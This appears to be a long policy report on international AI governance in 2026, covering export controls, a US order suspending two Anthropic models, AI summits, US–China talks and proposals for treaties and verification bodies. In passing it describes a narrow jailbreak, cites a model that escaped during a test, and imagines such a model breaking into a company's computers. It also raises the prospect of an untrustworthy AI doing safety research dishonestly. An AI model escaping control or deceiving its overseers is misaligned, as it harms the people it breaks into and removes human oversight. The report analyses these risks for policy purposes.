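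Controls may also become less effective over time. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argue that further curbs will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. These commentators want the controls to end, but Chinese chipmakers plausibly benefit from losing their strongest foreign competitor. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States nevertheless tightened its chip restrictions again just before the two presidents met in November.

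The US and Chinese governments are now considering limits on models as well as chips. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Washington was exploring whether to restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's best models. If China stopped publishing the weights of its strongest models, developers elsewhere would have less to build on, which might slow some of them. Foreign researchers would also lose their easiest way to check how dangerous those models are.

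### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most capable models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality on shared cloud systems, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

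Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as narrow. It essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said other public models could also do this, and that recalling models for this reason would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government's letter gave no specific details to compare with its account.

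The United States gave its allies no special treatment under its export controls on Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but when the prime minister's office asked for a British exemption, the White House replied that there was "zero chance". Anthropic had also been discussing access to Mythos with the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

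The department lifted the order on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and deal with security risks;
- work with the government on protocols for these and future models;
- report malicious activity.

The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. The White House Accord, by contrast, has no penalty for broken promises.

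In less than three weeks, one government shut down two models and obtained commitments about future ones, far more than any summit has achieved. But it published no standard that other developers could follow. The order may also discourage openness about flaws, since researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, reportedly raised the flaw at issue. The order restricted who could use the models but not how fast Anthropic could build the next ones.

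The government might find a second order easier to impose. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans, so the government would face fewer complaints at home.

The order strengthened demands abroad for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for it from politicians as different as the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) counts about 135 sovereign AI projects with public funding in 46 countries. Kerry, who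 was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed US surveillance in 2013, compares the order's damage to trust with the damage from those revelations.

Christakis (2026) argues that the order may have been a legitimate response to a security problem or a disproportionate one, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The order's short duration supports his view, as does the fact that American customers also lost access. But a government deciding whether to depend on American AI has to consider what the US government can do as well as what it intended this time. If even a few of the sovereign projects succeed, more developers will work near the frontier, and any later agreement to slow down will need more members.

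### What the summits agreed

Governments have also tried to set norms together, most visibly at four AI summits.

| Summit | Who signed | Who did not | Main agreement between governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | No country that attended | Frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, in a statement by ministers | China, which attended | To work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
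| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | AI should be inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 90 countries, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Voluntary cooperation, mostly on spreading the benefits of AI |

Even at Bletchley, China joined only the less practical of two agreements. In the other, a smaller group of mostly Western governments agreed with developers on testing models before and after release. The Seoul statement came closest to setting a common limit on dangerous AI. Ministers wanted proposals for thresholds in time for Paris, but the Paris statement contained none, and companies still set their own.

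Britain and the United States rejected the Paris text for different reasons. The British government thought it lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. In his speech in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Stricter wording might therefore have won over Britain but made American agreement even less likely.

The New Delhi declaration brought both countries back because it required very little. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House's science and technology office, also offered at that summit to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy", Kerry reports. The offer fit the US government's aim of exporting American AI, but four months later the order against Anthropic gave other countries a reason to doubt the offer.

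One lasting product of the series is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. Thirty countries, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The report describes the evidence on risks but deliberately recommends no policies, which makes it easier for rival governments to support or ignore.

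### Permanent forums

Other forums continue between summits, with narrower tasks.

| Forum | Members | Mandate | Output | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, and the EU at its launch | Improve and compare methods for testing AI | Joint tests and guidance | None |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting system | Developers that volunteer; the OECD runs it | Show how developers follow the G7's 2023 code of conduct | Public answers to a common questionnaire | None; the OECD does not verify the answers |
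| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | Assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks | An annual report without policy instructions | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and civil society taking part | Discuss how to govern AI | A summary by the co-chairs | None |

The institutes' joint tests are the most technical of these outputs. In 2024, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the first one, on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 model. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents. These tests help members find out how much a score depends on the method. The same model might score 40% at an institute that lets it try each task once and 60% at one that lets it try ten times. Governments that had agreed to stop any model scoring above 50% would then disagree about whether this one exceeded the limit.

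The network can't settle such disputes with China, which isn't a member, and it has no right to examine private models. Its members can test open-weight models without permission, but they need agreements with developers to test the strongest closed models. In late 2025, the network dropped safety from its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

Twenty organisations had answered the Hiroshima system's questionnaire by the time the OECD analysed the first round in 2025. The common format makes their practices easier to compare, but a company that does little can leave out awkward details or not take part.

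The UN bodies include far more of the world. The General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 and appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. The mandate of both bodies excludes military uses of AI. American opposition matters more on AI than on many other subjects because most frontier developers are American and the UN cannot reach them without their government.

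### US–China talks in 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have also begun to negotiate directly. Their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no concrete cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. They did not hold another for two years. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations were low, and an expert quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) thought officials might try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model.

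Xi's visit to Washington in September produced written commitments to the dialogue and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical but use different names for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese announcement uses "AI" throughout.

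Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. But Trump also warned that day that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

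China's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither point. It quotes only Xi's position that the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November |
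| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Guardrails, November | Agreed, with no details | Xi called for coordination on safety |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |

The September commitments are therefore firmer than the November ones, but they are vague. Berkowitz notes that neither government has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. If an American model escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese company's computers, the US government could quickly tell Chinese officials that the break-in was an accident and explain how to block the model. But the message would also reveal some of what the model could do, and the officials might not believe it.

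The military understanding has even less detail. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. A human could be "involved" by approving each strike, or just by giving an AI system a list of targets in the morning. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that one in writing.

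### China's own norms

Chinese officials bring their own rules to these talks. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to prevent it from producing banned content. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. To pass the tests in a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

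These rules have more legal force than American voluntary commitments, but they cover different dangers. Most of the 31 risks in the standard concern content, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The 2023 rules also exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they do little about a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally. Official guidance from September 2025 includes loss of human control among the risks of AI, but the guidance isn't binding.

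In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments through a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect their data and systems, and be more open about their safety work. These commitments resemble those American companies made to the White House in 2023. They don't include the promise made at the Seoul summit to stop if a company can't keep a model's risks below its thresholds. Zhipu had separately made that promise at Seoul, and MiniMax joined it after the summit.

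China presents itself as the partner of countries that lack advanced AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. At a conference there a year later, Xi promoted open-source AI and promised training for developing countries, Quartz reports, and China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, according to Asia Times. The United States has its own group under Pax Silica, a declaration in which 24 governments agreed to cooperate on AI supply chains, according to Kerry.

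Chinese open-weight models give this diplomacy a practical advantage, because a government that runs one on its own computers doesn't need to worry that Beijing will switch it off. China may restrict foreign access to its models, which would weaken that advantage. If countries divide into groups that buy their AI from one power or the other, each group may also adopt its supplier's safety norms, which would make a common standard harder to reach.

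### Whether rivals can agree

The events of 2026 can be read as evidence that rivalry rules out any serious agreement. Trump and Xi met three times in a year without limiting the training or release of any model, and the United States tightened chip controls while it negotiated. Each side can also suspect the other's motives. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators believed Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, while an American could suspect China of supporting safeguards because it is behind and would gain from a slowdown.

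Others think the two countries have enough in common for narrower cooperation. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing gives two examples of outcomes that benefit neither government: one government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack, and small groups could use AI to obtain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. Xiao (2026), the centre's deputy director, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition.

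These views conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different kinds of agreement. A slowdown is a prisoner's dilemma, but warning a rival about an accident is closer to a coordination problem, since the country that sends the warning also avoids retaliation. Rivals can agree to warn each other about accidents without much trust, but that doesn't remove the incentive to cheat on a slowdown.

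American proposals mostly follow this logic. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose modest exchanges about cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI, attended by technical experts as well as senior officials. They would leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This would keep the most bitter disputes out of the talks, but also several of the policies that most affect the pace of AI.

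In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent arrangement based partly on the regular talks the two countries' armed forces have held on safety at sea since 1998. They conclude that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks have survived a great deal of hostility, but China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

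An AI incident channel could fail in the same way when both sides most needed it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, which could provide a second route. Using the AI channel for minor incidents and false alarms would also help, because officials would learn whom to call and what the other side considers normal. A refusal to answer would then be a warning.

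## Proposed international institutions

If countries agreed to slow AI development, each would need to know that the others had slowed too. No existing international body can verify this or punish a government that cheats. Researchers have proposed several bodies that might, mostly by adapting existing organisations for climate science, aviation, nuclear power and physics.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) divides the tasks that international institutions could take on into scientific and regulatory ones. The scientific tasks are researching safety, building agreement about risks, and developing and sharing advanced AI. The regulatory tasks are setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. Staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which would be subject to such institutions, wrote the paper with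 academics.

| Design | Members | Information it receives | What it decides | Sanction | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel, like the IPCC on climate | Governments, which nominate experts | Published research | What the evidence shows | None | Slow or politicised reports |
| Certification body, like the one for aviation | Governments that regulate AI | Audits of national regulators | Which countries meet the standard | Members stop trading AI and chips with the country | Large markets stay outside |
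| Inspectorate, like the IAEA on nuclear power | Governments that accept inspectors | Declarations and visits to data centres | Whether a country has broken its promises | Referral to the UN Security Council | Vetoes and leaked secrets |
| Joint laboratory, like CERN in physics | Governments that pay for it, and developers | Members' models and research | What to study and who gets the results | Loss of access | Developers withhold their models |
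| Halt agreement | The United States, China and as many others as possible | The location and use of AI chips | Which training and research to allow | Economic sanctions, then disruption of the project | Secret projects and more efficient methods |

### A scientific panel

A scientific panel is the easiest of the proposed institutions to create because it can't give orders. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, reviews published research instead of doing its own. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote one recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Government representatives then approve the summary line by line, so their governments can't easily deny later the dangers it describes. The representatives can only make changes that are consistent with the scientists' full report.

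An AI panel would have much less research to review than the IPCC, and some of the best evidence is inside companies. It would also have to work faster. The IPCC's sixth round of assessments took almost eight years. At that pace, an AI panel that started when ChatGPT came out would finish in 2030. Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller, less official groups of scientists might do better. The new UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* already do some of this work.

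An international panel could make an agreement more likely. Some developers doubt that less worried rivals would match their caution, and shared evidence about the risks could reduce that doubt. But a government that accepts the evidence still gains if it continues while others slow down.

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose using trade to change that incentive. The International AI Organization they propose would certify countries rather than companies. It would cover only civilian AI, because they expect military agreements to take longer.

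The main model for the proposed institutions is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well each country supervises its airlines. Only ICAO's member countries, not ICAO itself, can ground planes. If a country falls short of ICAO's standards, the US aviation regulator can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

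The AI version would work in four steps:

1. The organisation agrees minimum safety standards with national regulators.
2. Each country puts them into law. It might license models that use more than 10^24 computing operations in training, the companies that build them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.
3. Auditors check both the country's law and whether officials enforce it.
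4. Certified countries refuse AI products from uncertified ones, and can refuse to sell them chips.

Suppose Country A and Country B each have an AI industry that earns 100 a year: 40 at home, 50 in certified countries and 10 elsewhere. Country A already meets the standard, at a cost of 10. Country B doesn't regulate AI.

| Country B's yearly result | Stays outside | Joins |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at home | 40 | 40 |
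| Sales in certified countries | 0 | 50 |
| Sales elsewhere | 10 | 10 |
| Loss from lack of imported chips | −20 | 0 |
| Cost of regulation | 0 | −10 |
| **Total** | **30** | **90** |

Country B is better off by 60 if it joins. Country A gains because B's companies can no longer undercut A's by avoiding the cost of safety, and because they are less likely to build a dangerous model that could harm people in A.

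Country A also has to enforce the ban while B stays outside. If losing B's cheaper products costs A's customers 3 a year, A will be tempted to keep buying them and leave enforcement to other members. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification, so A would risk losing its own sales of 50 if it kept buying from B to save 3.

The result depends heavily on who joins first. If certified countries bought only 5 of B's exports and supplied none of its chips, B would earn 95 outside and 90 inside, so it would stay out. China, with its large home market and its own chipmakers, is closer to this case than to the first one. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if an important member left, others could also leave, one after another.

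Countries with no AI industry would join mainly to keep buying chips and models. They might struggle to pay for a capable regulator, so the organisation could monitor companies for them and leave national governments to impose only the penalties.

The trade ban would be hardest to enforce on software. An airport can turn away a plane from an uncertified country, but a customs officer can't tell which AI model wrote the code in an imported product. People can also download an open-weight model without buying anything. The ban would therefore affect large companies' sales much more than the spread of the models.

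Some evidence supports using trade this way. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties failed to produce their intended effects, while those on trade and finance did better. But countries choose which treaties to sign, so the study can't prove that adding trade penalties to an AI treaty would make it work.

### An inspectorate, and the limits of the comparisons

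The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material directly rather than only auditing regulators. Governments declare their material, and the agency's inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The agency can report violations to the UN Security Council. An AI inspectorate could similarly visit data centres and catch a government that was protecting a developer it favoured.

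An inspector who understands a training run well enough to judge it may also learn how to copy it. Trager and colleagues mention the belief that some countries used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets. They propose that governments inspect their own countries' leading developers, which protects secrets better but requires other countries to trust those governments.

The Security Council would be little use against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both can veto its decisions.

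The nuclear comparison fails in other ways too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and stopped most others from acquiring any, so the strongest powers had a common interest in enforcing it. An AI slowdown would have to restrain the leaders in AI. Nuclear material and frontier models are both hard to make, but nuclear material can't be copied, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights onto a few drives.

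Inspectors can distinguish most reactor fuel from weapons material by its enrichment, which is usually below 5% for fuel and about 90% for weapons. No equivalent measurement exists for a general-purpose model that can help design both medicines and poisons. AI also has more than a billion users, whereas few people ever handle enriched uranium. Ho and colleagues point out that an international body would have to decide which systems to leave alone, and that a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next.

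Aviation is a better guide to ordinary product safety than to a race between states. Governments agree that planes should be safe, and few gain a strategic advantage from poor maintenance. Aviation regulators have also learned from a long series of accidents, each limited to the people on board and on the ground, whereas the worst AI accident might leave nobody able to improve the rules.

AI also changes faster than aviation. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, whereas AI capabilities advance faster than most governments can respond, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). If an audit took two years, the resulting certificate would describe how a country had regulated models that its developers no longer sold.

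### A joint laboratory

Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project similar to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments fund together because none wanted to pay for its machines alone. The project would have plenty of computing power and access to leading developers' models. Its researchers would look for ways to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse.

Developers might refuse to share their models with an international safety research project because competitors could copy them. Researchers can still develop many safety tests by sending a model questions, without seeing its weights. Studying a model's inner workings requires the weights, but an older and less sensitive model may be good enough. The project could also harm safety by hiring away the people who now check models inside companies, though joint appointments would reduce that risk.

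Ho and colleagues also consider a body that would develop or buy advanced AI and share it, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk purchases for poor countries. The body could offer access as a reward for following safety rules. However, the most useful models may also be the most dangerous to share, and many countries would need electricity, training and local businesses before they could benefit.

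In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more radical design, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. This would end the race between developers if everyone obeyed. But members would have to detect secret projects elsewhere, as with a complete halt, and agree on who controls the consortium.

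The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled the most dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs eliminated before the controls began. An AI consortium could face the same dispute if the leading country expected others to stop their projects before it handed over its own models.

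### What countries can check

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) distinguishes checks that a country can make without its rival's consent from those that require cooperation. The first group includes recruiting spies and studying satellite images, chip sales and electricity use, while the second includes visits to data centres. Countries will probably need both, because a government can use its own intelligence to decide where to ask for an inspection.

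Large training runs are the easiest target. Suppose that a chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, and that a developer wants to finish training in 90 days. The number of chips it needs depends on the size of the run:

| Training run | Chips needed | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | About 26,000 | Uses roughly as much electricity as 30,000 American homes |
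| 10^24 operations | About 260 | Fits in one large server room |
| 10^22 operations | About 3 | Fits under a desk |

Newer chips need less space for the same work, so these figures understate how easily a developer could hide a run today.

Better methods are harder to detect than chips because a researcher can carry a new idea in their head. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 operations to reach now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer that now needs a server room would need three chips.

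Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. They also suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements, although each side would have to trust that AI.

Inspectors might be able to check a training run without learning its secrets. Yonadav Shavit described one method in 2023, which works roughly as follows:

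1. Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The fingerprint identifies that version of the model but doesn't reveal its weights.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
4. The developer repeats parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust. The computer reports whether the results match the fingerprints and whether the run obeyed the rules, and nothing else.

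Random checks can be very effective. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who checks 300 has a 95% chance of choosing at least one of the 1,000:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If the country instead hides the 1,000 chips in an undeclared building, the inspector has no chance of choosing one. This is why Scher and colleagues want governments to find existing chips as well as track new ones. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

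Each side would also worry that the other had tampered with the trusted computer, and current chips may need new security features before their fingerprints are reliable. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, then rely more on built-in mechanisms as these improve.

Past negotiations suggest that the politics will be at least as hard as the engineering. The Chemical Weapons Convention got an inspectorate only after long arguments about how intrusive it should be. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, partly because small laboratories are hard to monitor and companies feared exposing their secrets. Frontier training runs are currently conspicuous, more like chemical plants than biology laboratories, but they will become less so as methods improve.

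### A treaty to halt development

The most far-reaching proposal is an agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. It would stop progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until people learn how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead an executive council and could later add other powerful countries.

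The main limits are:

- no new training runs above 10^24 operations;
- approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24;
- no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place outside monitored facilities;
- no research that would advance superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.

Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, including some above the training limit. One example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The treaty would also allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

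At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and four years to perform 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored group of chips could therefore exceed the lower threshold illegally, but could not reach the higher one soon enough for it to be useful. However, if methods kept improving threefold a year, in about four years a two-week run would be as effective as a four-year run is today. The limit on chips would therefore give lasting protection only if the limits on research also worked.

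Limits on research would be the hardest to define, because a technique that makes training cheaper could both bring superintelligence closer and cut the cost of a medical model. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they want to stop. Governments would monitor this research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and inspectors would look for unapproved methods in legal training runs. Governments might find a large programme this way, but probably not a new method developed by two researchers.

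AI progress since 2025 has made the plan harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI development before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. METR now attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. A treaty signed today would probably need some of the more intrusive controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

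One proposal is to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and then add limits in stages, because governments don't yet have the political will for a halt to AI development. Early stages, such as a register of large data centres, would be useful even if governments never agreed to the final stage, since a country can't verify any limit on training without knowing where the chips are.

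### The current plans compared

In September, Amodei described three possible levels of agreement between the United States and its adversaries (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

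The levels become harder partly because they require more intrusive checks. Outsiders can test a model once it is public, but to check a speed limit, they would need to know what a company was doing with unreleased models. Each government also has reasons to keep the first promise whatever the other does, because neither wants terrorists to have biological weapons.

Amodei thinks that slowing AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter an attack. The comparison is weaker if AI improves itself, because a small secret lead could grow, whereas a country with 1,000 missiles can still deter one that cheats and builds 1,200.

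The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that modelled Anthropic's training delay, wants a much longer slowdown. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario, called Plan A, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had not acted. In the scenario, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and countries deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase adapts nuclear deterrence to the computing power that AI needs. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who announced the plan in July, call it a recommendation rather than a prediction.

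Lifland, one of its co-authors, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to persuade China that it is serious. He then wants it to try to negotiate either Plan A or the halt agreement, which he calls Plan S. If China seemed determined to race whatever the United States offered, the United States would turn to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing the race and trying to slow China down.

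| | Amodei's proposals | Plan A | Halt agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Slower progress without a pause | Superintelligence no earlier than 2040 | No superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades |
| AI research | Continues, with a speed limit | Becomes public | Faces bans in dangerous areas |
| The American lead | Remains, with help from export controls | Disappears as others catch up | The United States gives it up |
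| If China refuses | Democracies coordinate among themselves | Plan B | An American halt would gain about six months |

Plan A would make all research public, while the halt agreement would have governments restrict it. Publishing research gives countries less reason to fear a rival's secret breakthrough, but it also lets a country that cheats use everyone's best methods. Under restrictions, a country that cheats has less to work with, but the others find it harder to know what it has discovered.

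### How long a slowdown needs to last

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. Lifland thinks many years are needed. Scher and colleagues say that even a five-year pause might not be enough.

Scher and colleagues argue for planning a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and because governments can end a long agreement early more easily than extend a short one. They add that countries would need time to prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. They don't want to rely on AI to do the safety research quickly, because an AI that isn't yet trustworthy might do it badly or dishonestly.

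Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the problems that researchers now study. The same reasoning counts against very long halts, since researchers who spent ten years with models frozen at today's level might learn much less in the last five years than in the first five. A long halt also postpones medical and economic benefits, and becomes harder to enforce each year if methods keep improving.

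Amodei's estimate of one or two years and the longer estimates are all based on judgement rather than measurement. A treaty could avoid fixing the length of the halt by making its end depend on results. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a scientific consensus that the methods work. The members would still have to agree on when those conditions had been met, and the country with the most to gain from restarting would probably be the first to conclude that they had.

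### Whether China would take part

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American efforts to win such a race could provoke one. Before Xi's visit in September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against relying on the two leaders to slow AI development, but also against ruling out that they might.

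Whether China would accept an agreement probably depends on how it would affect the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Even a deal that slowed both countries equally could look unfair to China. If China's best model were six months behind and both countries halved their pace, China would need a year to reach the level of today's best American model.

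Plan A and the halt agreement offer China a way to close the gap, which makes them more attractive to China and less attractive to the United States. Amodei's approach has the opposite problem, since he wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls. Salib thinks the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. Tighter chip controls would be an obvious way to carry out that threat, but they could also convince China that the real aim was to hold it back.

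China or the United States might also sign an agreement and then break it. Both would be more likely to comply if each expected to catch the other cheating early enough to respond. A treaty that lets countries keep their chips also lets them restart AI development quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using AI, but acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give other countries a decade or more to react.

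### Whether concentrated control is itself a danger

To enforce a slowdown, governments would need to track chips, monitor training and watch some researchers. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against its critics. A council of two countries would also decide what the rest of the world could build, and most people affected by its decisions could not vote in either country.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates such risks but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control between countries and transparency as safeguards.

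Plan A would reduce the danger by spreading advanced AI among dozens of companies, but inspectors would have more developers to watch. The exclusive consortium would leave them only one legal developer to watch, but would make whoever controlled it extremely powerful. Trager and colleagues look for a compromise in how an international body is run, proposing a board that includes countries with and without frontier developers, technical experts and civil society. They note that the IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and that an AI body could do the same to keep its most powerful members from leaving.
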